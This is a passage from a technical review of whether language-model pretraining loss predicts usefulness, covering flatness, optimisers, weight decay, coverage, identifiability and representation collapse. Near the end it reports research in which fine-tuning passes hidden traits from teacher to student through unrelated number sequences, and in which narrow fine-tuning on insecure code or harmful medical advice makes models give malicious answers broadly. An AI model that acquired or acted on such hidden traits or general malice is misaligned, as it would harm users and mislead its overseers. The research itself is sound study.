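The proof doesn't show that flat solutions are useful. In the two-weight example, $(1,1)$ and $(4,\,0.25)$ give identical predictions, and neither is more useful than the other. So Liu and colleagues analysed a case where flatness does matter. In their setup, each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model has to fill in a missing bracket. The downstream task is to subtract the number of right brackets from the number of left brackets in an arbitrary string.

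One solution uses two neurons that compute this difference directly. Another uses many random neurons whose outputs happen to combine into the right answer on the pretraining sentences. Many of these random neurons fire at once and their outputs largely cancel, which makes the loss sensitive to small changes in the weights. The two-neuron solution has no such cancellation and is flatter. Liu and colleagues prove that in this setting the flattest solution is almost certain to solve the downstream task perfectly, given enough labelled examples. The model has a single layer and uses squared error, so the result is more a proof that the mechanism is possible than an account of real language models.

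The measurements on the artificial text fitted the idea well. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As models grew with nearly constant loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But the proof covers plain SGD, and the researchers trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

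### Nexus and the choice of optimiser

If training favours some solutions over others with the same loss, one could try to design an optimiser that favours better ones. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, first released in April 2026) attempted this for language models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues start from the fact that a pretraining corpus mixes many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and that the loss averages over them. Near any solution the model reaches, each source has its own best setting of the weights. These settings may be close together at one solution and far apart at another with the same average loss, where the model's weights are a compromise between them. They expect the first kind of solution to do better on a new task, because the new task's best setting is likely to be nearby too.

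In a simplified case where the loss for every source is a bowl of the same curvature $a$, they prove that

$$\text{expected loss on a new task} = \text{training loss} + \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of sources and $\sigma^2$ measures the spread of their best settings. The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the sources. The benefit also shrinks as $K$ grows. If $a\sigma^2=1$, the extra loss is 0.5 with two sources but only 0.02 with fifty.

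Finding each source's best setting during training would be far too slow, so Nexus makes the sources' gradients point in similar directions instead. Ordinary training computes the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ for two batches at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus takes a small step of size $\gamma$ on the first batch with a copy of the model, and computes the second gradient from there. To a good approximation this gradient is $g_2-\gamma H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the Hessian for the second batch. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement of the copy is

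$$-\gamma\,(g_1+g_2)\;+\;\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The first term lowers the loss as usual, and the second aligns the two gradients more closely. Nexus passes this movement to a standard optimiser as if it were an ordinary gradient. The real method also normalises each gradient, because otherwise the optimiser could raise $g_1\cdot g_2$ by making the gradients larger. It needs almost no extra computation.

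The table below compares AdamW alone with AdamW plus Nexus on models with 3 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

| Training run | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.606 → 1.602 | 44% → 59% | 32% → 40% | 37.1% → 40.3% |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591 → 1.588 | 54% → 62% | 33% → 33% | 38.0% → 41.7% |
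| Different learning-rate schedule | 1.526 → 1.528 | 60% → 59% | 32% → 41% | 41.0% → 43.4% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappears under the other schedule, where AdamW alone reaches 60%. The average score and the average loss on the benchmark text are more reliable, since both improve in all three runs. The score rises by 2.4 to 3.7 points, and the loss falls by about 0.03 each time. The average gain also grows with model size, from 0.8 points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest.

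This seems to be good evidence that the choice of update rule can change a model's usefulness at nearly equal loss, on real text and at a realistic scale. But the loss is averaged over the whole mixture, which can hide a shift from one source to another. Chen and colleagues suggest that Nexus acts as if it automatically adjusted the mixture to favour scarce or difficult material. When they raised the share of mathematics in the corpus from 10% to 70%, the advantage on mathematics shrank and the advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. A defender of the objective-centred account could reply that usefulness still follows the loss if the loss is measured on the relevant kind of text. That reply doesn't work against the grammar experiments, where the pretraining and downstream sentences came from the same distribution.

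Chen and colleagues also tested Muon, a newer optimiser that many developers use in place of AdamW. Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points. The curves of downstream loss against pretraining loss during training were almost the same for Muon and AdamW. Muon's downstream advantage therefore seems to come from its lower pretraining loss, as the objective-centred account would predict. Changing the optimiser doesn't necessarily change which solution training reaches at a given loss, or at least not in a way that matters on these tests. Nexus doesn't yet work with Muon, and the combination did worse than Nexus with AdamW.

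### Weight decay

Weight decay, the small penalty on large weights, is a much older setting that can have a similar effect. Most developers set its strength to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different strengths, fine-tuned each on the same tasks and compared the results. They use *plasticity* to mean how well a pretrained model learns a new task during further training.

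In one set of runs, they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens per parameter. The default strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, while strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, both models with higher loss did better than the default one. A difference of 0.1 nats is large at this stage of training, more than three times Muon's gain over AdamW in the Nexus experiments.

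The best strength was not the same for the two purposes in four of the five groups of models:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best strength for pretraining loss | Best strength after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

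Stronger weight decay still helped when the researchers also varied the learning rate in pretraining and fine-tuning, but a strength of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

They also trained linear probes to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles at several layers of each pretrained model. Models with stronger weight decay generally had higher probe accuracy at every layer, and models with higher probe accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning goes better when the relevant information is already easy to extract from the model's representations. But stronger weight decay also simplified the matrices that control attention and reduced overfitting, so probe accuracy may not fully explain the better performance.

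Models with lower pretraining loss still tended to perform better overall, and the two criteria agreed for the largest model in the study. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models, or very long training, a clearly lower loss may matter more than plasticity. These runs therefore don't show that a frontier developer would do better to accept a worse loss.

### Does flatness explain the differences on real data?

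Flatness was the most specific explanation available in 2022, and O'Neill and colleagues tested it outside artificial text in their fine-tuning study. They estimated the trace for each run and checked whether flatter runs scored higher than others with the same loss. Across all runs, the trace did not reliably help predict scores once loss was taken into account, and for one combination of model and method, flatter runs tended to score lower.

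This experiment doesn't directly test the claim about pretraining. Liu and colleagues were comparing how well several pretrained models with equal loss adapt to a new task. Here, all the runs for a given model started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers scored each run on the task it had trained on.

O'Neill and colleagues make this point themselves and report some comparisons that come closer. In pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run scored higher 57% to 77% of the time. They also compared eight models fine-tuned with Muon or AdamW on a general instruction-following test, which wasn't the task the models had been trained on. The flatter models did better, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between trace and score, compared with −0.36 between loss and score. Eight models are very few, but this is the kind of result the flatness account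 predicts.

Sagawa and Kojima found that the trace fell almost steadily during pretraining of the chemical models, as the theory predicts. Yet results after fine-tuning levelled off, and probe results often declined. A smaller trace went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The loss was also falling, so this isn't a comparison at equal loss either. But it does show that one can't pick the best checkpoint of a real training run by choosing the flattest.

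So flatness is probably not the general explanation. It worked well for models trained on artificial text to near the lowest possible loss, but nobody has shown that it works as well for ordinary pretraining. The evidence that models with equal loss differ seems stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

### Coverage: what the average leaves out

The work so far looks in the weights or the representations for what explains later performance. The loss may instead be a poor summary of the model's own probabilities. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Nexus team, develop this idea for models that developers later improve by reinforcement learning or use by sampling many answers. Both procedures need the model to produce a good answer at least occasionally, since neither can reward or select an answer that never appears.

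Two models can have the same loss but make different predictions. Suppose every question has one correct answer, which the training data always give. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 13.5% on every question, so its KL divergence is 2 nats on each. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on 90% of questions and about two in a billion on the rest. Its KL divergence is roughly 0 on the first group and 20 nats on the second, which also averages 2 nats.

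With one attempt per question, model B gets 90% right and model A only 13.5%. With 100 attempts per question and a reliable grader to pick out a correct answer, A gets practically every question right, while B stays at 90%. The models have the same loss, but which one is better depends on the number of attempts.

The *coverage profile* makes this dependence explicit. For a true distribution $p$, a model $q$ and a number of attempts $N$,

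$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of real responses to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low, so despite the name, a lower value is better. With $N=100$, it is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Chen and colleagues prove that the error left after picking the best of about $N$ attempts is proportional to the coverage profile, measured against responses that do well on the task. The data must include such responses.

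The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{p}{q}$, and the coverage profile says how often the same quantity is large. A small average leaves little room for large values, which gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln (N/e)}.$$

So a low enough loss guarantees good coverage, but the divergence here is for a whole response, and it usually grows with length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would then take about $10^{44}$ attempts. Models used in practice do far better than this bound guarantees.

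Chen and colleagues explain the gap by showing that rare events can make the divergence large. If an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 doesn't occur in 500 training examples, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the model fails to cover only one real case in a thousand, so its coverage is excellent.

Long responses make the contrast more realistic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a type the model never saw in training, and the model loses 1 nat per token on those prompts. They add 0.1 nats to the average divergence if responses are 1,000 tokens long, and 1 nat if responses are 10,000 tokens long. The model fails on one prompt in 10,000 in both cases, so longer responses increase the loss without making failure more common.

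Their main theorem shows that maximum likelihood finds models with good coverage even when the divergence is huge. The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose a training set has 10,000 responses, and a candidate model gives 5% of them probabilities at least 1,000 times too low. Each of those 500 responses lowers the candidate's log-likelihood by at least $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats relative to the true distribution, about 3,450 nats in total. The candidate can outperform the true distribution on the other responses only by chance, and the proof limits how much it can gain that way. Its total likelihood is then lower than the true distribution's, so it can't be the maximum. This rules out models with poor coverage without requiring a proof that the maximum-likelihood model's divergence is small.

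The resulting bound improves with more data, and its main term also improves as $N$ increases. The bound does not depend explicitly on response length, although a richer class of models needs more data. Chen and colleagues describe this result by saying that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

They illustrated this with models trained on a graph-reasoning task where the true distribution was known, so they could compute both measures. When they made the sequences longer, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During training, the divergence improved steadily but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small numbers of attempts, but coverage was clearly the better predictor for large numbers, where the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one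 to use. A tournament procedure for comparing checkpoints, designed to account for coverage, chose better ones.

Loss can therefore be a poor measure of a model even when likelihood is a good objective for training it. A developer who finds that the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't the best has a reason to change how they choose checkpoints, but that alone is no reason to train on something other than next-token prediction. Much of the evidence that people cite against maximum likelihood shows only that loss is a poor measure.

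The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues analysed SGD on a simplified language model and found cases where coverage does get worse with longer responses, because some prompts produce much larger gradients than others. Normalising the gradients removed the problem, so the optimiser can affect coverage even here, where the objective mostly determines it.

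Coverage also depends only on a model's output probabilities. The look-up table in the grammar experiments has a KL divergence of zero, so its coverage is perfect, yet a linear probe performed worse on its representations than on those of any other model in the comparison.

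## From 2024: what the likelihood leaves undetermined in language models

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), with Huszár as a senior author, argue that some of the abilities people value most in language models don't follow from a low loss on unseen text, however low it gets. The argument resembles Huszár's 2017 one about latent variables.

The argument rests on *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely:

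$$p_{\theta'} = p_{\theta} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta' = \theta .$$

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of $\sigma(a+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Enough coin tosses will reveal $a+b$, so the sum is identifiable. The separate weights are not, because no number of tosses can distinguish $a=1,\,b=0$ from $a=0,\,b=1$. A neural network's weights are never all identifiable, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. It is more useful to ask which features of a model the data determine. If a feature isn't identifiable, models that differ in it can have the same loss on any amount of test data.

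### Prompts that never occur

Reizinger and colleagues start with an artificial language whose sequences all have the form $a^nb^n$, such as $ab$, $aabb$ and $aaabbb$. Two rules describe it: each sequence has as many $a$s as $b$s, and no $a$ comes after a $b$.

The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, so no grammatical sequence begins with it and it has probability zero. The KL divergence counts only sequences that occur, so a model can continue abaa in any way without raising its loss. The model may still follow the first rule, for example by adding bb to make three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues call this *rule extrapolation*.

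They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 256 tokens and tested them on eight-token prompts that can't begin a grammatical sequence. Only five of the 256 possible eight-token prompts can. They also trained two other kinds of model, adversarial and oracle, with an extra loss term on such prompts. The adversarial models learned to finish them with unequal numbers of a's and b's, and the oracle models with equal numbers.

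| Training | Validation loss | Completions that follow the first rule | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34% to 63% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | always 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63% to 100% |

An untrained transformer follows the rule 0% of the time, so standard training produced an ability that the loss never rewarded. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this ability to inductive bias.

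Even a model with the lowest possible loss could complete these prompts in any way, so the loss can't be what produced the 43.7%. That is true even though the losses differ slightly and fall in the same order as rule-following rises, which a defender of the objective-centred account could take to mean that the better predictors also extrapolated better. Better reasons for caution are that the experiment is small, with fewer than 130 different sequences in this language up to that length, and that hardly any prompt a person would type has a probability of exactly zero.

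### Nearly equal models

A prompt with several worked examples is improbable as ordinary text, but not impossible. If every sequence has positive probability, a KL divergence of zero determines how the model completes all of them. Trained models never reach zero, though, and Reizinger and colleagues prove that a KL divergence close to zero does not determine all of these completions.

They work in the setting of Xie and colleagues, where a perfect predictor learns a task from examples in its prompt. Let $p$ be the distribution of the text. For any $\epsilon>0$, and any prompt with a large enough number $n$ of examples, there is a distribution $q_n$ with

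$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n)\le\epsilon$$

whose most probable answer to the prompt is wrong. They call this $\epsilon$-non-identifiability: a property of $p$ that some distribution within $\epsilon$ of it lacks.

To build $q_n$, copy $p$ everywhere except immediately after a prompt of this form. Suppose that $p$ gives the right answer there a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2. Change these to 0.44 and 0.46, which leaves their sum the same but makes the wrong answer the most probable one. The change costs about 0.16 nats each time such a prompt occurs. But such prompts hardly ever occur, because a document has to put the separator between examples in exactly the right place $n$ times. If $c<1$ is an upper limit on the chance of this for one example, and $\delta$ is the gap between the two new probabilities (0.02 here), then

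$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n)\;\le\;\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\Big)\,c^{\,n}.$$

With $c=0.5$ and 20 examples, the bound is less than a millionth of a nat, so the difference is too small to detect with any realistic test set.

As defined, $q_n$ is a very strange model, since it fails on prompts with exactly $n$ examples but might succeed with one more. Making the same change for every longer prompt fixes this, and the total effect on the likelihood remains tiny because the individual effects form a geometric series.

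A more serious limitation is that nobody obtained $q_n$ by training. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even small transformers, whose loss is only nearly optimal, learn in context, which they again attribute to inductive bias. So the proposition shows that a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning, but it gives no reason to expect a trained model to lack it.

### Equal functions, different weights

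Two models with different weights can also compute exactly the same function. They give the same output for every prompt, including unlikely ones, but fine-tuning can change them in different ways.

The two-weight model from the flatness example shows how. It gives token A a probability of $\sigma(ab)$, so the weights $(1,1)$ and $(4,\,0.25)$ both give 0.731. Now fine-tune both on new data in which A appears half the time. With $g=\sigma(ab)-0.5$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the product to

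$$ab-\eta g\,(a^2+b^2)+\eta^2g^2\,ab .$$

For $\eta=0.1$, the probability falls to 0.722 in the first model and to 0.652 in the second. The product moves about eight times as far in the second model, although the two models were indistinguishable before the step.

Both models would eventually reach 0.5, so they differ only in speed. In a large network, the fine-tuning data also leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined, and the path of training can affect the final model. If so, no test of a pretrained model's outputs can fully predict how well it will fine-tune. Reizinger and colleagues therefore want separate measures of fine-tuning ability. Han and colleagues' results on weight decay suggest that such measures would be useful, though their models also differed in loss.

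### When equal probabilities fix the representation

For the vectors inside a model, there is a theorem that strongly favours the objective-centred account. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any model that scores an output by an inner product and converts the scores into probabilities. This includes language models such as GPT-2 as well as contrastive predictive coding. Let $h(x)$ be the final vector for a context $x$ and $u_v$ the vector for token $v$. If two such models give the same probabilities everywhere, and a condition that Roeder and colleagues call diversity holds, then there is an invertible matrix $A$ with

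$$h'(x)=A\,h(x)\quad\text{for every context } x .$$

The proof takes a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the normalising constant, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(v\mid x)}{p(w\mid x)} = (u_v-u_w)^\top h(x).$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the vectors have $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ pairs of tokens and put the differences $u_v-u_w$ in the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L'^\top h'(x)=L^\top h(x)$, and

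$$h'(x)=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top\,h(x).$$

The same matrix works for every context because $L$ and $L'$ depend only on the tokens.

Diversity means that these matrices have inverses. This requires at least $M+1$ tokens, with vectors that spread out in every direction. Language models easily have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, and the vectors in its smallest version have 768 dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes could meet the condition only if its final vectors had nine dimensions or fewer.

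A linear probe can undo a linear map, so any two language models that satisfy the conditions and give identical probabilities have final vectors that are equally useful to a linear probe, even if their architectures and optimisers differ. The theorem does not cover the look-up table in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because the table's representation consists of the probabilities themselves, whereas the vectors in the theorem are linearly related to the logarithms of the probabilities.

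Roeder and colleagues also used canonical correlation to check how far trained models behave like this. The method finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as closely as possible. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map turns one set into the other and 0 if they have no linear relation. In contrastive models trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation rose during training and was higher for models with wider layers or trained on more data. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the final layers were more alike than the earlier ones, as one would expect from the theorem.

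Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the GPT-2 comparison, because the four models have vectors of different lengths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes both this restriction and the diversity condition. If a model's context vectors have three dimensions but the differences between its token vectors all lie in a plane, the part of $h$ perpendicular to that plane has no effect on any probability, so it can take any value. The paper proves that two models have the same distribution exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their vectors that do affect the probabilities, whatever the remaining parts are.

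They then ask which linear patterns all equivalent models must share. For example, a linear probe on a model's vector for a text may recover the answer the model would give to the question "Is the text written in English?". Under suitable conditions, either every model with the same distribution has this property or none does.

Real models are more regular than the theory requires. In many of them, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". The theorem guarantees this only within the part of the vectors that affects the probabilities. But the parallels also appear in two-dimensional plots of the whole vectors, where large distortions in the rest of each vector would hide them. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the distortions must be small. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these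 models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours regular solutions.

These results cover only the last layer, while the most useful features often come from earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the idea to the middle of a network. If two networks have identical outputs, their intermediate vectors match after a rotation, reflection or shift, up to an error proportional to

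$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

Here $1+L$ limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances. The error is zero if they preserve distances exactly, but the square root is already 0.14 at $L=0.01$ and 0.46 at $L=0.1$. The limit is also hard to check in a real network. Common regularisation methods seem to push networks towards small $L$, so this guarantee depends partly on choices outside the loss.

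### Nearly equal probabilities do not

All these theorems assume identical probabilities, which real training never produces. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly identical probabilities give nearly matching representations. They prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this. For every $\epsilon>0$, some pair of models has a divergence below $\epsilon$ but final vectors that are far from any linear relation.

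In a small version of their construction, six tokens lie at equal intervals around a circle, in the order cat, dog, car, bus, tea, milk, and their vectors all have the same length $\rho$. Each context vector has length 1 and points within 10 degrees of the token that should come next. The second model swaps dog and car and moves their contexts with them, so every context keeps the same angle to its own token.

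A context that points 10 degrees away from its own token is at least 50 degrees from any other. The ratio between the probability of the right token and that of its nearest rival is therefore at least

$$e^{\rho(\cos 10^\circ-\cos 50^\circ)}\approx e^{0.342\,\rho}.$$

This is about 2.8 for $\rho=3$ and about 29,000 for $\rho=30$. As $\rho$ grows, both models put almost all their probability on the same token in each context, so the divergence between them goes to zero. The context vectors don't change. A linear map can stretch, rotate or mirror the circle, but it can't change which tokens are neighbours, so no linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's.

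This also affects how useful the vectors are. In the first model, a straight line separates the contexts for animals from those for vehicles. In the second, no straight line can separate them, because the order is cat, car, dog, bus.

When Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the average canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

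The result is compatible with Roeder and colleagues' theorem because its proof uses the ratios between all token probabilities, including very small ones. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, which is a large difference in the geometry but adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence.

The construction fits language less well than classification, because it makes the next token almost certain in every context. After "She poured herself a cup of", several drinks are plausible. A model with a low divergence must closely match the ratios between their probabilities, which limits how freely one could rearrange the vectors. Nielsen and colleagues reply that in many contexts only a few tokens are plausible, which leaves the ratios among thousands of others almost unconstrained.

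They also looked for the effect in trained networks. Two image classifiers, trained identically on CIFAR-10, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier and between automobiles and horses in the other, much like the swap in the proof, and the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were quite different despite the similar losses. The result is therefore analogous to the theorem but not an instance of it. The classifiers' final vectors also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which makes arrangements like these more likely.

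In a further experiment on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units, using 20 random seeds for each width. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their similarity varied less between runs. Roeder and colleagues had seen the same trend with width. This trend suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow, even though the theorem still holds for larger models.

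### Copying a teacher's probabilities

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They trained teachers to recognise 33 classes of birds and to represent an attribute such as crest colour so that a linear probe could read it. Some students then minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities. These students matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but the probe for the attribute did barely better than guessing, at about 3%. Other students matched the teacher's logits, which are the scores before conversion to probabilities. The probe did far better on those, and one version came within 17 percentage points of the teacher.

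In a sense, this is an ordinary training run that finds a bad solution. The students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the comparison isn't between models of equal loss. A defender of the objective-centred account could say that the better representation went with the better fit.

The paper also proves a guarantee for KL divergence, provided that neither model gives any token a probability below some $\tau$:

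$$(\text{logit distance})^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\;\mathrm{KL}.$$

A small logit distance ensures similar representations. But with 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats would give a bound of about 234,000, which is too large to be useful.

### Structure that appears and then collapses

The vectors can also lose useful structure as the loss approaches its minimum. Long passages of text are nearly always unique, so a model usually sees each long context with only one next token. Research on image classifiers has found that when each input has one fixed label and all labels are equally common, training eventually maps all inputs with the same label to a single point. The points for different labels end up equally far apart, so they no longer show which labels resemble each other. This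 is called *neural collapse*.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, asked why language models nevertheless represent similarities in meaning. They trained transformers on three artificial languages in which each context had exactly one correct next token. In the simplest, the context contained an identity number, a shade and a shape, and the answer combined a colour with a shape. For example, the answer to "768, dark red, small circle" was "red circle". The loss treated all eight possible answers as equally different from one another.

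Early in training, the vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue stars. In some models, the similarities between vectors matched the shared colours and shapes almost perfectly. This structure then faded, and after 10,000 passes through the data the vectors had moved towards the arrangement that depends only on the answer. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the early structure.

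The two more complex languages gave broadly similar results, though in the one with nested grammar, the learned structure peaked later and narrow models kept more of it. Zhao and colleagues also analysed a much simpler model, in which the context vector is a rescaled sum of token vectors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the first step of gradient descent favours the meaningful arrangement, but the collapsed arrangement has the lowest loss.

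After collapse, a linear probe trained on every shape could still separate red from blue, because a flat boundary can split eight equidistant points into any two groups. But a probe trained only on circles and squares would do no better than chance on stars, because the vector for a red star is no closer to that of a red circle than to that of a blue one.

In this case the loss does determine the final arrangement, and that arrangement is the worse one for later use. The helpful structure comes from the path gradient descent takes and from stopping early enough. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that representations kept improving after the loss had levelled off. Their models saw fresh text whose tokens could not be predicted with certainty, which is closer to how developers train language models. Zhao and colleagues trained on a small dataset repeated thousands of times, with one prediction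 per example, and they leave open whether the collapse would occur with fresh data. Real text also contains many short contexts that recur with different continuations, and because of these the loss itself favours placing similar contexts together.

### Fine-tuning that changes more than it should

Some evidence from full language models appeared in 2025, when Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

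1. Researchers give a teacher model some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on those answers.
4. They ask the student about animals, and it too tends to prefer cats.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about shared starting weights. In a simplified version, the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

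$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\,\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0 .$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training on numbers can therefore move the student's weights towards the teacher's overall, and the student can acquire the teacher's preference for cats as a result. If the student starts from unrelated weights, $\Delta$ is no longer the difference between the two models, so the argument doesn't apply.

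Later work has qualified the role of starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base language models that did not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture, although swapping teacher and student could change the result. According to the summary in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, traits can pass between different models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still argues that shared starting weights are necessary unless similar training data have given both models the relevant internal structures. It notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, which suggests that the signal isn't in their meaning.

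According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removed the effect. So the data do contain a faint trace of the trait, and the objective-centred account can explain part of the transfer. But it can't easily explain why the same numbers, under the same loss, give one student the trait but not another. The starting weights explain this much better, though the teacher's and student's need not be identical.

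Narrow fine-tuning can also have much broader effects than the data seem to require. In 2025, researchers found that models fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens by fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice. A model could fit those examples by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming malicious in general. Training led to the general solution by default, and the researchers got the narrow one only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects.

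They found that the broad solution reached a lower loss for a given size of change to the weights, and that random changes to the weights damaged it less. A preference for such solutions is closely related to the biases towards small norms and flat minima that researchers had already studied in simpler models, though here it made the model worse. This explanation is more specific than most appeals to inductive bias, because researchers can measure both properties using only questions about medicine.

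### Whether training finds the bad solutions

Much of the theory in this section depends on models constructed to make a point. A fair objection is that ordinary training may never produce them.

The critic seems to be right so far about in-context learning, since the failing model exists only in a proof. The objection is also fairly strong for representations, since the clearest examples in trained models are small classifiers and the mismatch shrinks in wider networks.

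It is weaker for rule extrapolation. The adversarial models needed an extra loss term, but the standard models did not, and their success rate still ranged from 34% to 63% between runs with almost the same loss. It is weakest for fine-tuning. The teachers were deliberately given unusual traits, but the students picked these up from ordinary fine-tuning on data that looked harmless, and the broad misbehaviour appeared without anyone training for it.

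Even where the objection succeeds, something other than the loss must be keeping training away from the bad solutions, so the objective-centred account still fails. Reizinger and colleagues accept this and compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, which makes some solutions more likely than others before any data are seen. They suggest that a property the likelihood does not determine might become identifiable if only the solutions that the training algorithm can reach are considered. The minimum-norm theorem for linear regression is a result of this kind.

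## 2023 to 2026: faults traced to next-token prediction, and proposed replacements

The objective-centred account has also gained evidence since 2023, much of it from the faults of language models. If the objective shapes what a model learns, researchers should be able to predict the model's faults by studying the objective. Some have succeeded in doing this, and others treat the faults as a reason to train on a different objective.

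### Better answers when the answer is likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that to understand a system, we should ask what problem shaped it, as biologists do when they explain why birds that store seeds have a good memory for places. Language models were shaped by the problem of predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. They predicted these effects even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

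They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Several used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
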